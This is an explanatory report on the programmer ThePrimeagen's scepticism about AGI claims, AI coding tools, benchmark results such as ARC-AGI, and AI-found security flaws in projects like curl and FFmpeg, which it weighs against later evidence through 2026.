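# ThePrimeagen's scepticism about AGI hype and AI lab announcements

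## Who ThePrimeagen is and what the general view of AI is

ThePrimeagen is the online name of Michael Paulson, a programmer and broadcaster who talks about software, mostly to developers. He worked at Netflix for ten years, mostly building tools for its other programmers. In a long interview from March 2025, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for ThePrimeagen*, he calls himself a tools engineer and a generalist. At Netflix he might spend one month writing the code that kept televisions in contact with a server and another writing the interface of an internal tool.

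He now streams programming live on Twitch and publishes videos on YouTube. He has taught or entertained millions of people there, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *ThePrimeagen*, the page for the same episode. Since 2025 he has also hosted The Standup, a weekly podcast, with the programmer TJ DeVries. The programmers Casey Muratori and Trash Dev often join them. Play Podcasts' *The Standup with ThePrimeagen*, a catalogue entry from June 2026, lists 61 episodes of about an hour each.

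Much of his commentary concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main product is the large language model, a program trained to predict text, which underlies both chatbots and coding tools. Labs compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it, so well-informed people can disagree about whether the same models qualify. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a writer who thought AGI had already arrived, because language models are general where earlier systems such as AlphaGo each had a single purpose. Generality alone would not meet the definition used here, since a general system can still do much intellectual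 work badly.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also shifted. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), predictions that AGI was close spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models (models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer). In the second half of the year, people came to expect AGI even later than they had before. ThePrimeagen spoke with Fridman in the earlier period, when many expected AGI soon.

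### Reading the record

ThePrimeagen has made most of his comments about AI aloud, often live and half in jest. For instance, The Standup's episode of 1 January 2026 offered the hosts' "best and spiciest predictions" for the year, and a line from it shouldn't be treated as a considered forecast. An opinion voiced on the show is also not necessarily his. According to the episode descriptions on Play Podcasts, DeVries led the January 2026 discussion of Sam Altman's Worldcoin project, so its claims are DeVries's unless ThePrimeagen adopted them.

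The interview with Fridman needs similar care. When Fridman remarked that AI is really bad at debugging, ThePrimeagen answered "Yeah", which is weaker evidence of his view than the explanation he then gave. He also credited DeVries with one of his worries, that companies will pay for a favoured place in a model's training data so that a chatbot recommends their products without anyone seeing an advertisement. For several of his 2026 videos, the most accessible accounts are summaries by other people or by language models, which give the gist of an argument but can't be relied on for its wording.

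### The view in March 2025

A little over four hours into an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked ThePrimeagen for his general view of AI. ThePrimeagen said it is very good to have for predictable work but not for other work. It did well with TypeScript, a popular language for the web, and poorly with Zig, a newer language with less documentation. He thought people often misjudge which tasks are hard for a model. He considered quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, about the simplest thing to ask for because it is so well documented, though it looks difficult to a beginner.

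He had started as an enthusiast. Nat Friedman, who then ran GitHub, saw a clip of him asking for Copilot, GitHub's tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and sent him early access. He was astonished the first time it completed an if statement correctly. He kept using it until about six months before the interview, or roughly the autumn of 2024. *AI is overrated*, an earlier freeCodeCamp interview, mentions in its full title that he had "ripped out" Copilot from his editor.

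He stopped using Copilot because he kept introducing bugs and could not work out why. He came to think he had been "autopiloting". He considers code less carefully when he reads it than when he writes it, and Copilot had turned him into a reviewer who let problems through. When he writes a small function, he also tends to think about what he will need two thousand lines later, and he lost that foresight when the code came quickly.

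He blamed himself for much of this. Programmers jokingly call a problem a "skill issue" when the fault lies with the user and not the tool, and he applied the phrase to himself seriously. He said his trouble with Copilot was no good reason for anyone else to avoid AI. He described himself as "not a AI negative person" and used models a lot outside programming. He had made two of them play a tower-defence game he had written, and had used OpenAI's models to turn his Twitch chat into questions from an invented engineering manager called Randall. He did not yet find models very useful for programming, and his attempts with Devin, a product sold as an AI software engineer, had ended with him rewriting the code. He was considering spending two weeks using Cursor, a code editor built around AI, to find out whether the tools had become good.

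His main complaint was about people who announce that the end is near and that programmers should stop programming. He said it "has nothing to do with" AI's capabilities. He cited a social media reply saying that no one in 2025 should be acquiring hard skills, meaning technical abilities, such as writing code, that take long practice. He called this damning advice to give young people.

ThePrimeagen argued that models get code wrong in a huge number of cases and start to go back and forth between bugs as a program grows. Someone who cannot program cannot step in, so they get stuck when the model does. He conceded that skipping programming skills may be a good bet for anyone who believes language models will be vastly superior to humans within a year. But he doubted that they would be, and he also doubted that there was enough computing power for everybody to use the tools at once.

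The concession matters more than he let on, because his case against the advice depends on a forecast of what models will be able to do, and it gets weaker as they make fewer mistakes. Even then, skipping programming is the riskier choice. A student who learns to program and later finds the skill redundant has lost some years of study, though perhaps gained habits of thought that carry over, while one who skips it will lack a skill they need if the models stop improving. Fridman added that someone who understands how computers work will steer an AI better, and ThePrimeagen agreed. He still wanted his own children to learn to program, though he accepted that in twenty years they might have to abandon the skill for a field nobody has thought of yet.

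Fridman thought programmers who ignore AI fall behind, because practice builds an intuition for what a model gets right and what it misses, and that intuition carries over to better models. ThePrimeagen questioned this, asking how anyone could fall behind if the next generation of tools would make today's prompting habits obsolete. He suggested that Fridman might be working with the punch cards of AI, and that a latecomer could start with the compiler. It is a good question, but it is easier to ask after two decades of programming than as a beginner.

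### Timelines

Fridman then asked him whether AI will eventually replace programmers, a question many developers had sent in. ThePrimeagen first objected to the word "eventually", which could mean five years or a hundred. He said that if AI kept improving at its current rate, programming as a hard skill would become unnecessary at some point "way, way down the road". He did not know when, and said he does not even try to predict it.

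He did not expect this in the near term. His reasons were that the technology still had leaps to make, that many companies did not let their staff use AI at all, and that every improvement in computing so far had led to more jobs. The last reason concerns employment rather than AI's ability. It is also weaker than it sounds, because earlier machines could not do the new jobs they created, and a sufficiently general AI might.

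He also thought plain English was too ambiguous to replace programming languages any time soon. He expected that people who pushed hard in that direction would end up inventing a more exact language for prompting, and would then be programming again. If English did work, he thought, many more people would write software, and somebody would have to maintain it. He advised programmers to learn to manage bigger projects and understand more of their layers. A programmer who could do that might run several AI tasks in different parts of a system and review each result as it came back.

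ThePrimeagen did not say that AGI is impossible, and his remark that a lot of skills will one day go out the window "due to immense computing systems" suggests he thinks it is possible. Neither man used the term AGI in the roughly forty minutes they spent on AI, and his only comments relevant to how close it is were about programming. His answer has an implication for AGI, since an AI that did most intellectual work as well as people would presumably write software too, but he did not draw that conclusion himself. He did criticise people for making public claims about AI that go beyond the evidence, and for giving career advice based on those claims. That criticism can be right however soon AGI comes, because a prediction can lack support when someone makes it and still come true.

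The estimate "way, way down the road" has held up less well than the refusal to name a date. By 2026 Wiblin was reviewing a lot of new evidence that AI progress had sped up, though he judged it less decisive than it first looked.

### What changed by 2026

ThePrimeagen did go back to AI for programming, with 99, his own tool for adding AI to Neovim, the keyboard-driven text editor he has long championed. *ThePrimeagen 99* (2026), a short recommendation on a developer's blog, shows that the tool was public by 2 January 2026. *99*, the notes he published with the code that month, presented it as a test of the ideal AI workflow for people without "skill issues". The tool let a programmer ask the AI only to fill in one function or replace one selected passage. For anything more general, he sent users to opencode, a coding agent, which is an AI system that edits and runs code over many steps to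 carry out a task. The restriction looks like a remedy for his trouble with Copilot, since it is harder to drift into autopilot over a single function.

By March 2026 he had loosened it. In a later version of the notes, ThePrimeagen wrote that the more he used 99, the more he found it better for "search and work" than for replacing pieces of code, and that the project was moving towards agents. The search command takes a request in plain words and returns a list of places in the code, with a note on each. This is close to what he had wanted in the Fridman interview, where he said he would rather have a model help him find a problem in a large code base than try to fix it.

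His principle had not changed. He wrote that the tool should augment programmers, not replace them, and that hand coding is "still very important". As evidence, he said the best products he knew of were still coded by hand, and contrasted opencode with Anthropic's Claude Code. This evidence is thin because it rests on one comparison, and two of opencode's developers are his partners in a coffee business.

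ThePrimeagen wasn't the only programmer to come round to the tools that winter. Wiblin recounts that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and programmer, dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 but two months later was calling them "alien tools" that were rocking the profession. ThePrimeagen's view changed less, and he made no comparable announcement.

His argument for hard skills shifted as well. *AI Amplifies Experience*, a machine-written summary of one of his videos that was online by May 2026, describes how, after twenty years of programming, he had begun to fear that AI had made his skills worthless, while public figures were boasting of tens of thousands of lines of code a day. He concluded that when code takes almost no effort to produce, knowing which code to write becomes more valuable, because bad decisions compound. His example was an AI that proposed making a separate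 copy of Chromium, the enormous program underneath Google's Chrome browser, which takes about six hours to compile, to get around a trivial problem with a web page. In the same video he pushed back against daily announcements on Twitter that somebody had achieved AGI, and against a forecast he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coding would be gone in twelve months.

In March 2025, ThePrimeagen argued that people needed skill because models wrote faulty code. A year later, his reason was that models might write good code for the wrong plan. The newer argument holds up better as models improve, but it would fail if they also learned to choose the plan well. One bad suggestion about Chromium is little evidence on whether they will.

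Other developers took ThePrimeagen to be saying something harsher. *Prime is right about AI* (YouTube Summaries, 2026) summarises a video of 5 May 2026 in which the developer and YouTuber Theo agreed with him that careless AI-written contributions burden reviewers, and that juniors who leave everything to an agent stop building intuition. Theo objected to the idea that agents do serious engineering more harm than good, and argued that experienced engineers who use them well can get more done. That harsher position is Theo's reading of ThePrimeagen, and it fits poorly with ThePrimeagen's work on an agent tool for his own use.

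ThePrimeagen took a middle position in another 2026 video, *Stop Being Tricked*, about games that AI had generated from a single prompt. According to *AI one-shot game demos vs. actually finished games ("demo porn")*, he found the clips impressive but rejected online claims that they were fake or that game developers were obsolete. Going by the summaries, he did not predict a date for AGI in either video.

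## Why benchmark scores and demos do not show general intelligence

ThePrimeagen's doubts about one-prompt games fit a wider view of which tasks are hard for a language model. He has never set it out as a formal argument, and the arrangement here is this report's. Models do well on predictable, well-documented work. Some of that work looks hard to people, so a model's success at it impresses them more than it should. Benchmarks and demos tend to favour such work. A high score or a striking demo is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle open-ended work, which an AGI would have to do.

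He made the points about predictable work and misjudged difficulty in the Fridman interview, which Metacast's *#461* (2025) dates to 22 March 2025. The argument about benchmarks and demos extends those points, and he came closest to making it in his 2026 video on generated games.

### Predictable work

A language model learns from existing text, which contains many examples of common patterns and very few of rare ones. ThePrimeagen therefore contrasted TypeScript, which is common in that text, with Zig, which is rare, and he extended the point to anything "cutting edge". He thought debugging worked in a similar way. As far as he could tell, a model reads the code and the bug report, predicts where the fault is most likely to be and changes the code there. He asked Fridman to correct him if he was wrong, and he blamed the same kind of prediction for the false bug reports that were reaching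 open-source projects.

ThePrimeagen made the remark about quicksort while he and Fridman were going through a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Most respondents did not think AI tools could handle complex tasks, and he offered quicksort as a task that only seems complex. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, putting the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then doing the same to each part until the list is in order. Programmers usually write it with recursion, where a function calls itself. ThePrimeagen told Fridman that as a student he once spent eight or ten hours in a computer lab failing to understand recursion. But textbooks have printed quicksort for decades, so a model that writes it perfectly may only be reproducing code that appeared often in its training data.

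Conversely, a job that feels routine to a programmer may be hard for a model because it depends on things nobody has written down.

By ThePrimeagen's own account, an AI could take over a fair amount of real work without being general, because much paid programming is predictable. He said that people who only write simple programs for storing and displaying records are doing something "slightly too complicated to automate", and compared it to building Lego from the instructions. He had done such work himself at Schedulicity, an early employer, where he took objects from a database, displayed them on a web page, and knew each morning exactly what he would do that day.

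The view also needs an independent way to tell which tasks are predictable. Otherwise anyone can call a task predictable after a model has done it, and no result could count against the claim.

### The Devin trial

ThePrimeagen's most detailed example of a model falling short is Devin, a coding agent. A user gives Devin a task and a project's code repository. Devin explores the code, makes the change and submits it to GitHub with an explanation, while the user does something else. ThePrimeagen loved the idea and hoped such an agent would fix the small bugs in a team's backlog that nobody gets round to.

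ThePrimeagen tried Devin on many tasks and kept narrowing them down. In the example he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he asked it to draw one icon, place it nicely on a web page and make it print a short message when clicked. Devin was more likely to succeed as the task got narrower, but only up to a point. It did "weird things" if he specified too little, and it could not do the job at all if he specified too much.

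He did not explain this pattern. A plausible reason is that a narrow request leaves the agent fewer choices to guess at, while each extra instruction gives it something else to get wrong. He had also said earlier in the interview that describing a change to a large program can take many pages, at which point it is quicker for a person to write the code.

Each time, he ended up rewriting Devin's code. He felt he was saving no time, and kept concluding that he should get better at Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, and do the work himself. Writing the request, checking the result and redoing it takes longer than doing the job once. But someone who could not write the page at all would have had no alternative, and might have been happy with Devin's icon.

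The trial is weak evidence about AI in general because ThePrimeagen gave no count of successes and failures and was judging one product at one time. It also doesn't fit well with his point about documentation, because Tailwind is widely used and well documented, which makes it much closer to TypeScript than to Zig. Devin probably lacked knowledge of this particular project and of what ThePrimeagen would accept as nicely placed, which no public documentation contains.

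Just before he described the trial, ThePrimeagen put his frustration another way: "I want an intern that cares." A human intern who has built a row of icons shows it to him, makes the changes he asks for, and may come back later, unasked, with a better idea. An intern who notices bad code while working on something else returns to fix it. A language model, he said, completes the task to whatever level it understood the prompt, then stops. He admitted that he was asking for far too much and was getting into *Blade Runner* territory.

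It matters more here whether a machine could behave as he described than whether it could really care. Fridman suggested that a trivial version of caring is restlessness, and that an AI could keep asking itself how to make the result better. He thought the hard part was knowing when to stop, which he called taste. ThePrimeagen had already run into this problem with Randall, an engineering manager he invented. The program used about eight queries to OpenAI's models, asking for ten questions based on the Twitch chat, then asking the model to choose one and reword it in Randall's voice. ThePrimeagen could easily get the model to go back over its work, but he had not found the right number of rounds. With too many, it lost the original question, and with too few, it sounded too much like the chat.

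### Reactions to o1, o3 and later models

An obvious objection is that ThePrimeagen's experience came from an older kind of model. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in 2024. The company previewed its successor, o3, that December and released it in April 2025, a few weeks after the Fridman interview. The only model version ThePrimeagen named in that discussion was Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model that predates o1. He had set it against an OpenAI model in his tower-defence game. Claude did better in the daytime and OpenAI's model did better at night, and he had no idea why, so the daytime games alone would have been a misleading test of which model was better.

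Web searches found no reaction from ThePrimeagen to the reasoning ability of o1, o3 or a later model, though he may well have given one on a stream, on YouTube or on X. Play Podcasts lists episodes of The Standup, a podcast he co-hosts, from June 2025 to June 2026, all released after o1 and o3, and no title or description mentions either model. The closest match is an episode of 2 July 2025 on how the hosts use AI. ThePrimeagen gives his own take for about five minutes, and the topics include AI failing in complex code bases, but the description does not attribute that point to any one host. An October 2025 episode has a segment on the GPT-5 launch, but its description does not summarise his opinion.

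There is no dated statement in which he stood by the predictability argument or revised it in light of reasoning models. His work on 99 suggests that he came to find AI more useful for programming, but it doesn't show whether any single model changed his mind.

### ARC-AGI

A fair test of the argument needs tasks that a model cannot have memorised. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI for this purpose. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, and the organisers keep some puzzles private. Language models did badly at first, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

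In December 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 such puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet's account of the test for ARC Prize, reports that the smaller run drew 6 samples per puzzle and cost about $26 per puzzle, while the larger run drew 1,024 samples and cost about $4,560. Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost roughly $5.

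Chollet's explanation of why earlier models had failed is close to ThePrimeagen's view, but it adds a mechanism. He thought of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt fetches the matching program and the model applies it, which works well for familiar tasks and badly for new ones. He believed that o3 had got past this limit. It appeared to search through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging them, until it had put together one that suited the puzzle. Chollet acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked, but its score is hard to explain if models can only repeat familiar solutions. ThePrimeagen's account fitted the tools he had used, but it was already out of date for the best model in existence when he gave it.

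OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much it had helped. OpenAI's staff replied that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the public set exists for training. Training on them could not have given o3 the answers to the private puzzles, but it could have taught the model what kind of rule to look for, which makes the result somewhat less impressive as a demonstration of adapting to unfamiliar problems.

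Even without that complication, the score did not amount to AGI, and Chollet said so, writing that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. At the more expensive setting, it missed about 9% of a public set of 400 puzzles that people find straightforward. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the AI critic Gary Marcus agreed with the psychologist Brenden Lake that the test should never have had AGI in its name. Marcus argued that passing it is at most necessary for general intelligence and certainly not sufficient. Even Noam Brown of OpenAI thought people were reading too much into the result, according to *o3 oh my*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

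The next version of the test proved them right. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but puzzles that are harder for AI, and Chollet's early testing suggested that o3 might score under 30% on it. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%. This score is not directly comparable with the 75.7% from December on the earlier version, because OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. But anyone who took the December score as a measure of general ability would have expected far more than 3% from a model with the same name on puzzles of the same kind.

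By November 2026 that gap had closed too. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments, it scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%.

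These scores are strong evidence against the idea that models succeed only where the answer is well documented, but weaker evidence that AGI has arrived. Chollet proposed that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, and his organisation could still devise them in March 2026. A model took only eight months to catch up, though, so such tasks are becoming evidence against AGI for shorter periods.

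A change in the setup around one model raised its score from 70.3% to 100%, so neither figure measures the model alone. Devin's results also depended on how ThePrimeagen framed the task.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a more systematic reason to distrust any single score. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses a theory of human cognition from psychology to divide general intelligence into ten domains. A system could be excellent in one domain and poor in another, so a perfect result on one kind of puzzle would leave most of the domains untested. People can argue about the choice of domains, but the same problem arises under any definition that requires breadth.

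People who think highly of the models can also distrust benchmarks. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) is enthusiastic about coding agents and describes Claude Code as a great experience that handles a wide range of tasks. But it also argues that the benchmark scores published with new models no longer convey much. It recommends using several models all the time, because there is no clear rule for which agent suits which job.

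### Freelance projects and coding agents

ThePrimeagen's argument was about open-ended work, which actual jobs test more directly than puzzles do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. His scepticism about agents was well founded at that point, because models with excellent scores on other tests still failed at almost every whole job they were given.

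Thirteen months later the figure was 41.3%, which Anthropic (2026) reported for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best agent still fails on this index more often than it succeeds, so it is not a general replacement for a freelancer. But the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in about a year. A case against AGI that depends on agents failing at most complex work will no longer hold if the rate drops another nine percentage points, which may happen soon.

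The change came sooner in programming, ThePrimeagen's own field. Willison (2026) wrote in January that two models from the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had passed a threshold that made many much harder coding problems solvable. In February Willison quoted Karpathy as saying, with a number of caveats, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *November Inflection* (2026) is by a programmer who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025, after almost four decades, and has since shipped plenty of AI-written code. These are personal impressions rather than measurements, but so was the Devin trial, and ThePrimeagen's bad experience from before March 2025 can't outweigh better ones from people who used much newer models.

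The reply most relevant to the Devin trial comes from David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails and a guest on The Standup in October 2025. In his January 2026 blog post *Promoting AI agents*, he recalled telling Fridman the previous summer that he did not let AI write his code directly. He attributed about half of that resistance to the models not being good enough, since rewriting their code took him longer than writing it himself. By the time of the post, that was no longer the case. He was using agents, under his supervision, to fix small bugs and finish substantial features, and he urged sceptics to try again.

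Heinemeier Hansson did not accept the grander claims, and said that if he kept to his standards of quality, he was nowhere near having AI write 90% of his code, as some people boasted of doing online. ThePrimeagen would probably agree, but the two differ over what a failed trial proves. ThePrimeagen attributed his disappointment partly to language models not caring about the tasks they finish. Heinemeier Hansson had the same complaint about rewriting, but for him it largely went away when the models improved. ThePrimeagen's own move towards agents in March 2026 is some evidence that Heinemeier Hansson had the better explanation.

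## Can language models find real security flaws?

In March 2025 ThePrimeagen argued that language models could not analyse code well enough to find security flaws, and that people were using them to overwhelm software projects with false reports. He returned to the subject in May 2026, when the tools were much better. Both times his main example was curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes often about the reports he receives, so both claims can be checked. The first was out of date within months, while the claim that reports burden projects still holds, although accurate reports now cause most of that burden.

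### False reports to curl

Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain curl. Anyone can read its code and report a fault, and until early 2026 the project paid a reward, known as a bug bounty, for security flaws. In January 2024 Stenberg published an article complaining about reports written with language models. Describing the article to Fridman, ThePrimeagen said that when Stenberg asked a sender how to reproduce a flaw, the code would turn out to make the flaw impossible.

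On the Lex Fridman Podcast he illustrated this with strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text from one place in memory to another without checking that it will fit. If the text is too long, the copy overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which can be a serious security flaw. Programmers therefore learn to distrust strcpy, and much writing about security warns against it. In ThePrimeagen's example, an earlier line checks the length of the text and exits before the copy if the text is too long, so the reported overflow cannot happen.

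He concluded that models can't analyse code "beyond just like basic text prediction". He was applying his argument about predictable work to security. A model trained on many warnings about strcpy will produce another one, whether or not the surrounding code makes the warning true.

The example explains a real kind of mistake, but the reports to curl were poor evidence of what models could do. Stenberg saw only what people chose to send him, and a bounty tempts people to send many unchecked reports. A false report shows that a model made an error and that its user passed it on. A careful user of the same model might have thrown out the bad findings and kept a good one.

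ThePrimeagen's second claim was that the reports burden the people who receive them. He called this a "denial of attention", after the denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests until it cannot answer its real users. A model can write a plausible report in seconds, while a maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong, and can't ignore it in case it is right. He expected people to send such reports on purpose, to demotivate maintainers and damage their projects. He presented the phrase "denial of attention" as his own, though YouTube Summaries' *Mythos unleashed on Opensource* (2026), a machine-written summary of a later video, credits it to Stenberg's article.

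ThePrimeagen was right about the burden of low-effort AI reports. *Listened to Open Source Security* (2025), a blogger's note on a podcast interview with Stenberg that May, also compares them to a denial-of-service attack, and mentions that curl had begun banning people who sent them. Stenberg (2026) recalled in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports got worse during 2025 and early 2026. Curl shut its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. The prospect of a reward is enough to explain most of these reports without the deliberate sabotage that ThePrimeagen predicted.

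### Big Sleep and FFmpeg

In autumn 2025 the maintainers of FFmpeg also complained about an AI report, but this time the flaw was real. FFmpeg is free software for playing and converting video, and Chrome, Firefox and YouTube rely on it. Big Sleep, an AI agent from Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found a bug in the part of FFmpeg that decodes the video in *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. The maintainers called the finding "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, and slop is a common insult for careless AI output.

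The maintainers fixed the bug, then asked Google either to fund the project or to stop sending such reports. WLUG's *FFmpeg To Google* traces the dispute to a Project Zero policy from that July. Under the policy, Google announces within a week that it has reported a flaw, and releases the full details after ninety days whether or not anyone has fixed it.

A deadline like this makes sense for a large company that might otherwise leave its customers exposed. It is harder to justify for volunteers, especially when the company setting it makes money from products that contain their work and could have sent a fix with the report. But that is an argument for Google to do more of the repairs, not to stop looking. The bug was there before Big Sleep found it, and somebody with worse intentions could have run a similar tool.

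The hosts of The Standup discussed the dispute on 9 November 2025. The chapter titles on Play Podcasts show that they compared AI bug finders with conventional static analysis tools, which check code without running it. They also discussed whether Google owed the maintainers anything and how long it takes to sort through reports. One chapter, "Prime weighs in", lasts under two minutes. Searches turned up no transcript, and the listing doesn't indicate which side ThePrimeagen took.

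The case counts against his claim from March, whatever he thought of Google's conduct, because an AI system had examined a large, difficult codebase and found a fault that the maintainers agreed to fix.

### Claude Mythos

The claims became much larger in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited number of partners access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for security research, according to *The Curious Case of Claude Mythos Preview* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The company warned that the model could cause widespread disruption if the public had it, according to PBS News Hour's *Anthropic's new AI model raises fears about high-tech risks* (2026). It said Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, as Sonatype's *What Is Mythos?* recounts. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* relays the broadest claim, that the model had found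 thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The Standup released an episode titled "What Mythos Means for Software Security" on 18 April. Its listing has no description, and searches found no transcript of this one either. The best record of ThePrimeagen's opinion is the video he published on his own channel on 13 May, which YouTube Summaries covers. In it he went through a blog post Stenberg had written two days earlier.

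Anthropic had offered Stenberg access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. After some delays, someone who already had access ran the model on curl for him. It analysed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl's security team spent several hours checking them. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Mythos also reported about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and nearly all were genuine.

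Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had, though he acknowledged that it might do better on other programs.

According to YouTube Summaries, ThePrimeagen largely agreed. He considered Mythos an incremental improvement and thought its publicity was aimed at developers as customers. He pointed out that all five of the model's findings had been presented with equal confidence, though only one held up. He also rejected a declaration by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that zero-days (flaws that attackers learn of before anyone can fix them) were "numbered". He argued that better tools help attackers as well as defenders, and that people still need expertise to use them well.

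According to another machine-written summary of the video, Video Highlight's *Mythos unleashed on Opensource*, ThePrimeagen described AI security tools as largely useless at first but effective by early 2026. If that summary is accurate, he no longer held the view he gave Fridman that models can't analyse code. He doesn't connect the two statements in either summary.

A single scan of curl is a weak test of Mythos. Programmers have been checking curl for decades, and other AI tools had already examined it, which ThePrimeagen gave as part of the reason Mythos found so little. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry took the result as a sign that curl is robust. The scan is evidence against the idea that Mythos could find serious flaws in any program at will, but it doesn't show how well the model does on code that has had less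 attention.

### What the models can find

Stenberg's post counts more against ThePrimeagen's old claim than against Anthropic. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were security vulnerabilities. So the tools were finding real faults in curl, ThePrimeagen's own example, within about half a year of the Fridman interview. Stenberg judged them significantly better at finding faults than any traditional code analyser.

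Stenberg also explained what they do differently. They can notice when a comment describes one behaviour while the code below it does another, and they can recognise code that breaks the rules of an internet protocol or misuses a third-party library. This takes much more than flagging functions known to be risky. The models may still work by predicting text, but that evidently doesn't stop them from analysing code. In his experience, they find new instances of familiar kinds of flaw but have not discovered a new kind.

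Reports from outsiders improved as well. In March 2026, after curl had closed its bounty and moved its reporting to a different site, Stenberg found that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now showed signs of AI. Better models are one possible reason, but closing the bounty had also removed the incentive to send junk. Closing it can't explain why people found more real flaws, though. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's post, the volume of reports doubled again while the share that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16%. Stenberg saw the same trend in a poll of dozens of projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel.

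A confirmation rate of 15% still means that most reports don't identify a real vulnerability, though many of these describe real bugs that don't affect security. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl's code, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced a list of 22 issues. As of Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Models have become good at finding bugs but are less good at identifying which ones affect security, so ThePrimeagen's insistence on human expertise is better supported than his original claim.

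In August 2026, the security company Wiz used AI models from Google and OpenAI, along with its own tool, to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. According to a timeline Willison quotes, Wiz confirmed the flaw against Drupal and WordPress, two of the most common systems for building websites, within two days.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Fixes are better evidence of real flaws than reports are, because a company has little reason to fix a flaw that isn't real.

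Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that over 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded worldwide by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Because the total has more than doubled while the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, to roughly 1,400.

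### The work left for maintainers

Better reports have not saved maintainers time, because an accurate report takes longer to handle than a false one, which only has to be disproved. Stenberg has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an explanation. In April, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that the "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami", which was taking him hours a day.

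By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) expected the project to publish at least sixty vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 in its entire history up to early May. He was worried about his colleagues, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. He was still glad of the fixes because each one improved curl, and he noted that all the flaws found in recent years had been of low or medium severity. But in October, curl brought a release forward to fix a more serious flaw along with 21 others. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* does not mention whether AI found the more serious flaw.

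ThePrimeagen's phrase fits this situation well, but his explanation does not. He blamed false reports and, in future, malicious ones, whereas curl's maintainers ran short of attention because so many reports deserved attention. That makes the problem harder to solve, since a project can ban people who send junk but would be foolish to ban people who find real flaws.

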